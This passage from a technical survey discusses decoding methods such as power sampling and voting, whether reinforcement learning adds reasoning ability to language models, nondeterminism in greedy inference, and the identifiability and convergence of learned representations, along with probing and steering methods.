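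Power sampling also takes more computation. Karan and Du estimate that it generates 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary decoding on MATH500. Ji and colleagues cut the delay more than tenfold by estimating the factor for continuations directly from a few trial completions. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, rewrote mainly around the tokens where the model is uncertain, since long stretches of a solution are nearly certain and rewriting them changes almost nothing. Their method reached 75.8 percent on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and across their tests it ran at up to 12.6 times the speed of the original method.

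It is less clear that the power distribution itself explains the gains. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) found in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that the samplers do not get close to their target distribution with a realistic amount of computation. Generating several answers and keeping the one with the best grade reproduced most of the benefit. When they trained a model to match the power distribution much more closely than the samplers do, the gains were noisy and appeared only for some models and tasks. They conclude that the benefit comes from selecting texts to which the model already assigns high probability, which is a simpler aim than matching p(x)^α.

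### A harder test

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied how much of the benefit of reinforcement learning can be reproduced on harder problems by changing the decoder. They compared Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-weight model, with a version they had trained using GRPO. Their main test was the 120 problems from the 2022 to 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Each model wrote 16 solutions per problem. The average share of correct solutions (pass@1) was 10.0 percent for the base model and 19.3 percent for the trained one.

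Power sampling brought no consistent gain. On the 30 problems from 2024, it scored 9.6 percent, compared with 10.0 for ordinary sampling and 16.7 for greedy decoding. On the problems from 2025, it scored 13.8 percent, compared with 9.6 for ordinary sampling and 13.3 for greedy decoding. The length of the solutions seems to have been part of the problem. With power sampling, the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2 to 22.4 percent, and more responses ended in repetition. Power sampling did help on the easier MATH-500 problems, raising scores by 2.4 to 3.5 points across three base models.

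That last figure is much smaller than Karan and Du's 25 points, but the two studies used different baselines. Zhang and colleagues' baseline used a temperature of 0.6 and a nucleus limit of 0.95, whereas Karan and Du's used a temperature of 1. Compared with low-temperature sampling, Karan and Du's method gained 3 to 8 points on MATH500. The two studies roughly agree on that test, and the disappointing result is on the AIME.

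Zhang and colleagues then let the decoder use information from the trained model. The trained model nearly always opens with "Alright", so they forced the base model to begin with that word and let it generate the rest. In another experiment, both models processed the text at every step. When their greedy choices differed, the decoder used the trained model's token. Otherwise, it sampled from the base model.

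| What writes the answer | What comes from the trained model | pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Nothing | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to open with "Alright" | The opening word | 13.2% |
| The same, with the base model's greedy token wherever the two disagree | The opening word and the places of disagreement | 14.7% |
| Base model, with the trained model's token wherever the two disagree | About 4% of the tokens | 18.4% |
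| Trained model | Everything | 19.3% |

Borrowing about one token in 25 therefore recovered nine tenths of the gain. The base model continues from each borrowed token, so these tokens also affect the text that follows, and its solutions grew to nearly twice their usual length. Simple rules could not replace the borrowed tokens. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" where the trained model tends to write it cut the base model's score to 4.5 percent. The gain from "Alright" is modest but probably real, since separate runs of the unaltered base model ranged only from about 8.2 to 10.3 percent.

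### Selecting and importing

Greedy decoding, temperature, nucleus sampling, voting and power sampling bring out what the base model can do, because they select among its outputs using only its own probabilities. The decoder that borrows tokens relies on another model for the decisions that mattered, so its 18.4 percent is a score for the two models together. That score is still some evidence of the base model's ability, since the base model generated 96 percent of the text and could continue from the borrowed tokens to a right answer.

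Forcing the model to output "Alright" is an intermediate case. The word contains no mathematics and anyone could have typed it, but the researchers knew to try it because they had seen the trained model use it. Forcing the word works much like a good prompt, which Harding and Sharadin would count among the background conditions of an ability.

When a decoder generates several answers and keeps the best, whether it adds to the model's ability depends on how it chooses. A decoder that keeps the answer to which the model gives the highest probability only selects among the model's own answers, but one that checks each answer against an answer key gets the hardest part of the task from outside the model.

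On the AIME, voting succeeded where power sampling did not. Zhang and colleagues' figures for each year imply that the base model's most frequent answer among 16 was correct for 20 of the 120 problems, or 16.7 percent, well above its average of 10.0 percent, though with only 30 problems a year the figures are noisy. Voting adds up all the derivations that lead to the same answer, while power sampling favours single derivations that have a high probability as text, whether or not others reach the same answer. With the same voting, the trained model solved 31 problems, so selection narrowed the gap but did not close it.

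### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, not its decoder, but researchers disagree about whether it does more than a good decoder could. Some think it only sharpens the base model's output distribution, so that correct solutions the model could already produce become more frequent. Ji and colleagues take the success of power sampling as strong support for this view.

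Much of the evidence comes from pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and researchers average this over the problems in a test. In Zhang and colleagues' larger run, the trained model led at k = 1 by 19.8 to 10.3 percent. At k = 256 the base model had caught up, with 61.6 percent against 61.4. A model with 8 billion weights showed the same pattern, with the base model slightly ahead at the end.

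A test with two problems shows how this can happen. Suppose the base model solves each problem on 10 percent of attempts, and training raises the first to 40 percent but lowers the second to zero. The trained model's pass@1 is then 20 percent, compared with the base model's 10 percent. But the base model's pass@k is higher from k = 7 onward. With 50 attempts, it has a 99.5 percent chance of solving each problem, while the trained model can still solve only the first.

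*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces such losses to problems that the base model solves only rarely. Training uses a small group of attempts at each problem. If a rare success does not appear in the group, training does not reinforce it, and it can become less likely as other habits are reinforced. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which training shifts probability between strategies shared across problems. It proves that, once the strategies are specialised, every update that raises pass@1 lowers the chance of success on some problem.

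The opposing view is that training can enable a model to solve problems the base model could not. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that standard training tends to stay within the base model's range, because a problem with no successful attempt gives the training nothing to reinforce. It proposes adding outside structure, in this case a curriculum, to make the first successes possible. The test would be whether the trained model can solve problems that the base model failed when both are given the same large number of attempts.

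Results at large k are hard to interpret, though. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has a 23 percent chance of answering a problem correctly at least once in 256 attempts. The base model's 61.6 percent is far above that, but some of its late successes may be lucky. The solution to any problem is "already in" the base model in a weak sense, but in that sense it is also in UNIFORM, the program that picks its tokens at random.

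Part of the dispute is therefore about the word "ability". If an ability requires reliable success, then a model that goes from solving a problem once in 50 attempts to solving it half the time has gained one, even if it could already produce each of its solutions before. If rare success is enough, training has only made an existing ability easier to use. But the narrower claim that training does what power sampling does can be tested, and it failed on the AIME. A likely reason is that power sampling favours probable texts, while reinforcement learning rewards correct ones. The two criteria mostly agree on MATH-500, where the base model is right about 71 percent of the time. On five sixths of the AIME problems, the base model's most frequent answer was wrong, so favouring probable texts helps little.

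With the borrowed tokens, the combination of base and trained model solved 67.5 percent of the AIME problems within 256 attempts, about six points more than either model alone. The lead over the trained model is statistically significant, while the lead over the base model narrowly misses significance. The result suggests that the trained model's own pass@256 understates what it learned, because some of its choices are more useful when another model writes the rest. As Zhang and colleagues point out, it does not prove that training created new lines of reasoning. All these models are small by the standards of late 2026, and the results may differ in larger ones.

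### Whether the ability belongs to the model or to the pair

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that much of what people describe as an emergent property of a model is really a property "of the model-decoder pair". On this view, a claim that a model can solve a problem is incomplete unless it specifies the decoder. The two-token example supports this view, because replacing greedy decoding with voting can raise the score from 0 to nearly 100 percent, as large a change as any that comes from replacing the model.

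The usual reply is that a generic decoder only reveals abilities the model already has. Karan and Du, for example, write that base models are more capable than current sampling methods show. The best argument for this reply comes from applying the same decoders to UNIFORM. Raising equal probabilities to a power leaves them equal, and a vote among random answers gives no good reason to prefer the winner. Voting and power sampling are short procedures that contain nothing specific to algebra or French, and they help only if the model's probabilities already favour correct answers. So anything specific to the task must come from the model.

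The decoder still contributes to the result. Power sampling keeps drafts, compares them and discards some, which uses nearly nine times the usual computation. Someone who can do long division only on paper does know long division, but still relies on the paper to do it. It seems fairest to attribute the knowledge to the model and the performance to the model and decoder together.

The reply also needs a limit on which decoders count. Take a decoder that ignores the model's probabilities, passes the question to a calculator and prints the result. With this decoder every model adds perfectly, UNIFORM included. If a model had an ability whenever some decoder produced success, every model would have every ability. The same happens if a decoder may check answers against a key and try as often as it likes, because any model that gives the right answer some probability will get there in the end.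 (Probes raise a parallel problem, since a powerful enough probe could work out the answer itself instead of reading it from the hidden states.)

It is reasonable to admit only decoders that take all their information about the task from the model's probabilities, apply the same rule to every question, and have a limited number of attempts. This allows greedy decoding, temperature, voting and power sampling, but excludes the calculator, the answer key and the borrowed tokens. The restriction is somewhat imprecise because researchers choose settings by looking at results. Karan and Du, for example, chose α = 4 because it did best on reasoning tasks, and used a different temperature for general requests. But one or two settings can carry only a little information about the task.

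Training can move an ability that depends on both a model and its decoder into the model's weights alone. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) describes a sampler that raised a model's score by 12.4 points by drawing 16 candidates for each answer. Once trained to imitate the sampler's output, the model kept 11.6 of those points while generating a single answer without search.

For Singh's argument, this means that the labelled final hidden states and the token vectors determine a range of scores, one for each admissible decoder, rather than a single level of skill. That is still a substantial claim, and it is more accurate than a claim about "the" ability that doesn't name the decoder.

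### Why greedy decoding still varies

In practice, greedy decoding often gives different answers to the same prompt, although we have so far treated it as a fixed procedure. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial services' outputs for the same prompt vary even at temperature zero.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100 after rounding, and adding 0.4 again still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A language model computes its scores from a great many such sums. Servers process several users' prompts together in a batch, and the software chooses the order of addition according to the batch size. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the lab's main finding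 that answers vary chiefly because the number of requests to the server varies, which changes the batch size.

The rounding errors are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost tied, meaning that d has nearly the same inner product with both unembedding vectors, as it did at (1,1) in the three-token example. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small model on the same texts alone and in batches of 32. The most probable token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions (0.19 percent), and in every case the top two scores were within 0.05 of each other. When they ran the texts alone a second time, nothing changed.

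A single changed token can alter everything that follows, so even a low rate of change per token can affect many answers. At 0.19 percent per token, nearly a third of 200-token answers would contain at least one change. On a set of school mathematics problems, 53.8 percent of the answers differed between the two conditions. Training the model to separate its two leading candidates more clearly reduced this to 38.1 percent but lowered accuracy by one to three points.

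Many of these differences are harmless changes of wording, but some affect the score. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran greedy decoding on 12 combinations of graphics processor, number of processors and batch size. With the common 16-bit format BF16, the accuracy of one 7-billion-weight reasoning model on the 2024 AIME had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points. The test has only 30 problems, so this is a difference of about three problems. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the standard deviation was about 1 point. With 32-bit numbers, the variation on the AIME disappeared.

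Engineers can remove the variation with software that always adds numbers in the same order. The version described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) runs about 34 percent slower on average. Without such measures, the final hidden state that a server computes depends slightly on the rest of the batch as well as on the prompt. Singh's composition function maps each context to exactly one point, so it describes an idealised model that real machines only approximate. The difference is negligible for most questions about ability, because a disposition to succeed does not depend on one near-tie, but it matters when someone infers an ability from a single greedy run.

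## How much of the geometry is fixed by the model's outputs

A model's final hidden state for each context and its unembedding vector for each token together determine its next-token probabilities. The probabilities only partly determine the vectors, because two models can give the same probabilities after every context and still have very different angles between their vectors. Such models have the same abilities under any decoding procedure, so those abilities cannot depend on the angles that differ.

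### A change that leaves every output the same

Take any invertible matrix A. Replace every final hidden state d with Ad, and every unembedding vector w with A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of A (its inverse with rows and columns exchanged). Each score is then

(Ad)·(A⁻ᵀw) = dᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀw = d·w

because Aᵀ and A⁻ᵀ cancel. The scores stay the same, and so do the probabilities that softmax computes from them.

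The hidden states (2,0) and (1,1) from the three-token example are 45 degrees apart. The matrix diag(3, 1/3) triples the first entry of a vector and divides the second by three, while diag(1/3, 3) does the opposite.

| Matrix A | (2,0) becomes | (1,1) becomes | Angle between them | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | 45° | 0.71 |
| diag(3, 1/3) | (6, 0) | (3, 1/3) | 6° | 0.99 |
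| diag(1/3, 3) | (2/3, 0) | (1/3, 3) | 84° | 0.11 |

In the second row, the vectors for tokens A, B and C become (1/3, 0), (0, 3) and (−1/3, 0), so the hidden state (3, 1/3) still gives them scores of 1, 1 and −1. Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, is often used to measure how similarly a model represents two texts. By that measure, the two contexts are nearly identical in one model and almost unrelated in another, although the models behave in exactly the same way.

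Nearest neighbours can change too. Suppose a third context has the hidden state (1,3). The nearest neighbour of (1,1) is (2,0) before the change by diag(3, 1/3), and the third context's state afterwards. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) made the general point that learned embeddings can have unique inner products but arbitrary cosine similarities.

There is a second freedom. Adding the same vector to every unembedding vector raises all the scores after a given context by the same amount, which softmax cancels. If we add (0,5) to all three token vectors, the scores at (1,1) become 6, 6 and 4, but the probabilities are still 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. So the outputs do not even fix a single inner product d·w_i. They fix the inner product with a difference between two token vectors, which equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

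d·(w_i − w_j) = log [P(i) / P(j)]

Linear separability also survives. If a flat boundary separates the hidden states of French contexts from those of English ones, A moves the boundary along with the points, and the moved boundary still separates them. A linear probe with weights u works equally well after the change if its weights become A⁻ᵀu. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, sort common measurements by whether they survive such a change. Invertible linear maps preserve the dimension of a subspace and whether two subspaces intersect, but not angles, lengths or the order of distances. They also note that many researchers train probes with a penalty on large weights, and that the effect of this penalty depends on how the space is stretched.

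### What real architectures rule out

Real models don't have all of this freedom. If all hidden states had to have the same length, diag(3, 1/3) would usually be impossible, because it lengthens some vectors more than others. If they also pointed in enough different directions, only rotations and reflections would remain, and these preserve angles. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) makes this reply for embeddings that training confines to a sphere.

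The final normalisation in a language model is less restrictive, because its learned gain and offset change the lengths again. An engineer could triple the gain and offset for one entry, divide those for another by three, and adjust the unembedding vectors to match. The result would be an ordinary transformer with the same outputs and different angles. Weight tying is a stronger restriction, because changing the unembedding vectors then also changes the vectors that enter the first layer. Other weights might be able to compensate, but editing the last step alone would no longer be enough to keep the outputs the same.

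Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in a trained model are facts about that model, since it has one particular set of weights. But they argue that a property which differs between models with the same outputs belongs to the particular weights and the training that produced them. They say researchers should show that the property recurs across training runs before attributing it to anything more general. This standard seems right, but few studies of a single model meet it.

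Another response is to choose the inner product explicitly. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the "causal inner product", which amounts to picking one matrix A that puts hidden states and token vectors into a common space without changing the outputs. Park, Choe and Veitch, who proposed it, chose it to make concepts that can vary independently lie at right angles, so the right angles partly reflect that choice. Yao and colleagues cite an objection by Golechha and colleagues that nearly right angles can arise in high-dimensional spaces regardless of what the model has learned.

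### When the outputs fix everything else

Under a fairly mild condition, the representations of two models with the same outputs can differ only by the matrix A and the common shift of the token vectors. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) present this linear identifiability theorem in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, building on earlier work by Khemakhem, Roeder and their colleagues.

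Suppose two models share a vocabulary and have final hidden states with the same number of entries, M. Write d and d′ for their hidden states after the same context. Choose a reference token 0 and write v_i = w_i − w_0 for the difference between the vector of token i and that of the reference token. The first model meets the diversity condition if its differences v_i span all M dimensions and the differences between its hidden states do so too. If the two models then give every token the same probability after every context, there is a single invertible matrix A such that, for all contexts and tokens,

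d = A d′ and v_i = A⁻ᵀ v′_i

Two models that differ only in this way are linearly equivalent.

Equal probabilities mean equal log ratios, so v_i·d = v′_i·d′ for every token. Let L be a matrix whose columns are linearly independent differences for M tokens, and let L′ be the matrix for the same tokens in the second model. Then Lᵀd = L′ᵀd′, so d = L⁻ᵀL′ᵀd′. The matrix L⁻ᵀL′ᵀ is A. It depends only on token vectors, so it is the same for every context.

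The theorem applies to models with any number of layers and any internal computation. The condition is easy to meet because a model like GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions. The three-token example meets it too, so every two-dimensional model with the same outputs is a rotated, stretched, sheared or reflected version of that picture, possibly with all the token vectors shifted by the same amount.

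*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to models that fail the diversity condition or have different numbers of dimensions. If we added a third entry to every hidden state in the example and a zero to every token vector, the third entry would never affect a score. It could be 0 after one context and 100 after the next, following no linear rule. Marconato and colleagues show how to project away such unused parts. The remaining parts have the same dimension in all models with the same outputs and differ only by an invertible linear map.

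This settles which of the linear patterns that researchers report are consequences of a model's behaviour. A well-known example is that the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Within the part of the space that affects the scores, this holds exactly when

log [P(easy) / P(easiest)] = β · log [P(lucky) / P(luckiest)]

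after every context, with the same nonzero number β. That is a fact about outputs, so either all models with those outputs have the pattern or none do. In the idle part of the space, the same two differences can point anywhere. Marconato and colleagues prove a similar all-or-none result for some probes. If a linear map of a text's hidden state gives the model's yes-or-no answer to "Is the text written in English?", the same is true in every equivalent model, provided that the relevant directions lie in the part that affects the scores.

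### When the outputs are only nearly the same

Separately trained models practically never have exactly the same probabilities. Marconato and colleagues give one reason why they could not all reach the true distribution of text: softmax gives every sequence some probability, while some sequences never occur. The practical question is whether nearly equal outputs come with nearly equivalent geometry. Nielsen and colleagues proved that they need not if closeness means a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions p and q over the next token, this is

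KL(p‖q) = Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i)

averaged over contexts. The log ratio for each token counts in proportion to its probability p_i, so a large disagreement about a very improbable token adds almost nothing. But the proof of the identifiability theorem uses the log ratios of improbable tokens just as much as those of probable ones.

In a simplified version of their construction, two models each have five token vectors spaced evenly around a circle. The order around the circle is A, B, C, D, E in the first model and A, D, B, E, C in the second. There are five equally common kinds of context, one for each token, and in both models the hidden state has length 1 and points in the direction of the right token's vector. No linear transformation turns the first model's hidden states into the second's. With token vectors of length 3, both models give the right token a probability of 0.79, and the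 KL divergence between them is 0.65 because they rank the wrong tokens differently. Increasing the length of the token vectors to 20, without changing the hidden states, raises the right token's probability above 0.99999 in both models and reduces the divergence to about 0.00004.

Nielsen and colleagues measured this with the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when two sets of vectors are linear transformations of each other and near 0 when they have no linear relation. When they lengthened the token vectors from 3 to 18 in a simulation, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the correlation never rose above 0.001. Two models can therefore both get arbitrarily close to a perfect training loss and still arrange their hidden states quite differently, at least when each input has a single right answer. Ordinary text often allows several plausible next words, which probably constrains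 the geometry more than this extreme case.

They found a similar pattern in trained networks. They repeatedly trained an image classifier with two-dimensional final vectors on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. The trucks lay between the cars and the ships in one run, and between the cars and the horses in another. These two networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. The KL divergence between their outputs was about 1.1, which is not small, so the experiment shows that equally good models can differ in geometry, a weaker result than the theorem. Two dimensions also leave little room for ten categories, so it is hard to say how often such differences arise in spaces with thousands of dimensions.

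### A distance that does constrain the geometry

Nielsen and colleagues also define a distance between output distributions that does imply similar representations when it is small. For each token, they take its log probability in each model, divide it by how much it varies across inputs (relative to a reference token), and measure how much the difference between the two results varies. They then do the same with inputs and tokens swapped. The distance is essentially the largest of these values, so an improbable token counts as much as a probable one. In the simulation with ever longer token vectors, this distance stayed at about 1.3.

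If this distance is at most ε, then the dissimilarity of the representations, on a scale where 0 means equivalent, is at most 2Mε. This guarantee is weak for large models because it is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two dimensions but about 0.0001 for 4,096. Even the CIFAR-10 networks were too far apart for it to apply.

*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler distance, the square root of the average squared difference between the two models' scores after the scores for each context are centred on zero. If the scores vary enough in every direction, a small distance guarantees a high canonical correlation. A small enough KL divergence also guarantees this if every token's probability is always at least some minimum τ, because the squared distance is then at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence.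 But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million.

This matters for distillation, in which a "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher", usually by minimising KL divergence. One experiment in the 2026 study used pictures of birds from 33 species, with labels for attributes such as crest colour. Students trained in the usual way matched or beat the teacher at naming the species, but linear probes on their hidden states identified the attributes only slightly more often than chance, about 3 percent. Students trained to match the teacher's scores kept much more of this information. The best came within 17 percentage points of the teacher on attributes, although it was less accurate on species. The students trained on scores also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence, so the comparison is partly confounded. Still, in this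 experiment a property that could be read from one network was almost unreadable from another that did the main task as well.

### Earlier layers

All these theorems concern the last hidden state and the unembedding vectors. Nielsen and colleagues describe extending them to earlier layers as an open problem. The comparison above between a model that adds by carrying and one that looks up its sums suggests that any results for those layers will be weaker.

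Attention heads show this freedom clearly. A head compares positions by taking inner products between two kinds of vector, queries and keys. In ordinary attention, multiplying all of a head's queries by an invertible matrix and its keys by the inverse transpose leaves every inner product unchanged, but can change the angles between keys. (Some ways of encoding position allow fewer such matrices, but still enough to change these angles.) The hidden states in the residual stream stay the same. Yao and colleagues apply this to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. KeyDiff could discard different tokens in two models with identical outputs. The method may work well in practice, but the angles it relies on depend on the model's particular weights.

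### Whether trained models converge anyway

Many different representations can produce the same outputs, but training may never produce much of that variety. Nielsen and colleagues found some evidence of this in small networks that sorted points in a plane into categories. They trained twenty networks at each width from 16 to 256 units per layer and kept those with an accuracy above 90 percent. Wider networks had output distributions that were closer to one another under the 2025 distance, and their representations were more similar.

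*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes a much bolder claim, that neural networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", even when some learn from text and others from images. The paper suggests three causes. The more tasks a network is trained on, the fewer representations work well for all of them. Larger networks are more likely to reach the best representation. Deep networks also tend to settle on simple solutions, which narrows the choice further.

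The main test used Wikipedia pictures with captions. For each picture, the researchers found the ten most similar pictures according to a vision model and the ten captions most similar to its own according to a language model, then counted how many of those captions belonged to those pictures. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more matches it had with the vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks also resembled one another more.

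The result depends on what counts as similar. Yao and colleagues' classification shows how much the common measures differ:

| Measure | What it compares | Changes that leave it the same |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical correlation | Whether one set of vectors is a linear transformation of the other | Any invertible linear map |
| Centred kernel alignment (linear CKA) | All the inner products between inputs, after centring | Rotation and uniform scaling |
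| Nearest-neighbour agreement | Which inputs lie closest to each input | Rotation and uniform scaling |
| Distance | How far apart the inputs lie | Rotation only |

Equal outputs guarantee agreement only on the first measure, so agreement between neighbours would need another explanation, such as similar data or training. But if the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, any two sets of linearly independent vectors match perfectly on the first measure. Using it to compare 4,096-dimensional vectors on 1,000 captions would therefore be uninformative.

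Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models can look more alike by chance. Wider vectors raise CKA even between unrelated representations, and deeper models offer more pairs of layers to pick the best match from. To correct for both effects, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their pictures, and measured how much the real scores exceeded the shuffled ones. After this correction, the correlation between CKA and the quality of the language model fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour similarity stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models' representations converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

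Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even the nearest neighbours in vision and language models agree in detail. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 captions make up about 1 percent of the set, so two captions may count as neighbours just because both are about cars. When they searched 15 million captions, the share of neighbours that matched between a vision and a language model fell from 13.5 to 0.8 percent. The share stayed stable if the number of neighbours grew with the set. They also found that recent language models no longer follow the trend of better models matching vision models more closely when they measured quality with reasoning tests.

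A larger set makes the test stricter, as Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle*, so some of the fall is expected. But pairs of models of the same kind, such as two language models, still shared 35 to 62 percent of their neighbours in the large sets, so the stricter test cannot explain the whole difference.

Researchers also dispute whether agreement extends beyond close neighbours. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) joined all inputs into a single tree with the shortest possible total length for each model, then compared which links two models shared. Better models shared more links, but the trend flattened when the links also had to have similar lengths. Shi and colleagues object that such a tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In their tests, these made up about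 88 percent of the shared links, so the tree comparison mostly repeats the neighbour test. They also question Gröger and colleagues' negative result, because correcting a maximum over many layers can itself remove the trend in CKA. At a fixed middle layer or the last layer, the corrected trend kept its direction.

Even full agreement between models' representations would not establish the "Platonic" part of the hypothesis. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations, since models could also agree because they learned the same spurious correlations. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings align but argues that whatever corresponds to Plato's forms is not itself a representation, so representations could not converge to it.

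The evidence of similarity is stronger when only language models are compared. Koepke and colleagues gave six models from different families detailed captions of pictures and ranked the pairs of captions within each category by cosine distance. The rankings from any two models correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. Cosine distances can differ greatly between models with identical outputs, so the outputs alone do not explain this agreement. Overlapping training text and similar architectures are likely causes, but this comparison cannot distinguish their effects from convergence on the structure of the world.

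## Whether the model uses the geometry that researchers find

Separately trained language models often arrange the same texts in similar ways, but even a regular arrangement may not affect what a model writes. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model and a copy with one extra neuron in a layer. The extra neuron takes the value −1 when the subject of the sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine, but it has no outgoing connections, so both models write exactly the same text.

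In the enlarged model, a plot of the hidden states would show two separate groups along the new entry, and a probe could read the subject's gender without error. But changing the neuron's value during a run would not affect the output. A structure can therefore be visible in the hidden states and readable by a probe even if the model doesn't use it. To show that the model uses a structure, a researcher has to intervene by changing it and find that the output changes as predicted.

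### How probes, steering and patching work

To train a probe, a researcher collects hidden states at one layer and position for texts with known labels, such as sentences with singular and plural subjects. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes w·h + b from each hidden state h and predicts "plural" if the result is positive. The researcher fits w and b on some of the texts and measures accuracy on the rest. With 1,000 texts and vectors of 4,096 entries, a linear probe can usually fit even random labels, so only its accuracy on new texts is informative.

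A probe's accuracy on held-out texts can mislead, because the same words occur in the training texts and the probe may have memorised which ones are plural. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. The researcher gives each word an arbitrary label by tossing a coin, keeps that label wherever the word occurs, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe can succeed at this only by memorising words. If it scores 95 percent on plurals and 90 percent on the arbitrary labels, its success with plurals is weak evidence of how the model organises grammar. If the control score were near 50 percent, the same score on plurals would be much stronger evidence.

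Steering tests whether a direction affects the output. The researcher chooses a direction v, often the difference between the average hidden states of two groups of texts, and replaces the hidden state h with h + αv at one layer, so that the later layers work from the changed vector. A large enough push in any direction will disturb the output, so a good experiment compares the push along v with an equally large one in an unrelated direction. The predicted effect should also be specific. For example, a push towards "plural" should change "is" to "are" and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged.

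Patching copies part of one run into another. Suppose the model first processes "The keys to the cabinet", and the researcher saves its hidden state at some layer. The model then processes "The key to the cabinet", and the researcher overwrites all or part of the hidden state at the same layer with the saved values. If the model now gives "are" a higher probability than "is", the copied part contained something that the later layers use. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, call this an interchange intervention and point out that the copied values occur in the network for some input, which steering does not ensure. But a whole hidden state carries everything the model has retained about the other text, so researchers who want to isolate one piece of information copy only a few neurons or directions. The resulting mixture may be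 a vector that the model never produces by itself.

### Patterns in the steps of an argument

Some results show that structure exists without showing whether the model uses it. In *The Geometry of Reasoning*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote out the same logical derivations on different topics and in different languages, and recorded a vector after each step. The positions of these vectors depended mostly on the topic, but the differences between consecutive vectors were more alike for derivations with the same logical form, even when the topics were unrelated. When the researchers shuffled the order of the statements, the differences became much less alike, while the positions remained similar.

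This makes it likely that the hidden states reflect logical form in some way. But derivations with the same form also use words like "if" and "therefore" at the same points, and these words might shift the hidden states in similar ways regardless of the logic. Shuffling the statements also moves these words, so it doesn't rule out this explanation. These comparisons also don't establish that a model relies on the pattern to determine what follows from what.

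### A rule that changes without warning

In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) measured geometry and ran interventions. On each trial of their task, a model sees one of four invented words, such as "baf" or "teq", and answers "left" or "right". A correct answer earns $25 or $5, and a wrong one earns nothing. The task has two hidden contexts, and each word's correct answer in one context is wrong in the other. The context switches without notice after 15 to 32 trials.

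After a switch, a participant who learns word by word has to make a mistake with each word, while one who has grasped the structure can reverse all four answers after a single mistake. The test of inference is therefore the first trial with a different word after that mistake. Zeng and Wang gave the task as text to 11 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and counted a session as showing inference if accuracy on these trials was significantly above chance. Of the usable sessions, 16.2 percent met this criterion.

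They then applied three measures to the hidden states just before each answer. The first two were the accuracy of an ordinary linear probe for the context and the accuracy of a probe trained on some of the words and tested on others. The third, the parallelism score, measures whether switching context moves the hidden state in the same direction for every word.

A two-dimensional example shows how the measures can differ. Suppose "baf" has the hidden state (0,0) in context 1 and (0,1) in context 2, while "teq" has (3,0) and (3,1). Both words move by (0,1) when the context changes, so their parallelism is 1, and a probe trained on "baf" also works for "teq". If we swapped the two states for "teq", a separate probe for each word could still tell the contexts apart, but the parallelism would be −1 and the probe trained on "baf" would always be wrong about "teq".

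| Measure | Sessions without inference | Sessions with inference |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for which word appeared | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Probe for the context | 78.8% | 86.2% |
| Context probe tested on other words | 75.4% | 85.0% |
| Parallelism of the context direction | 0.41 | 0.50 |

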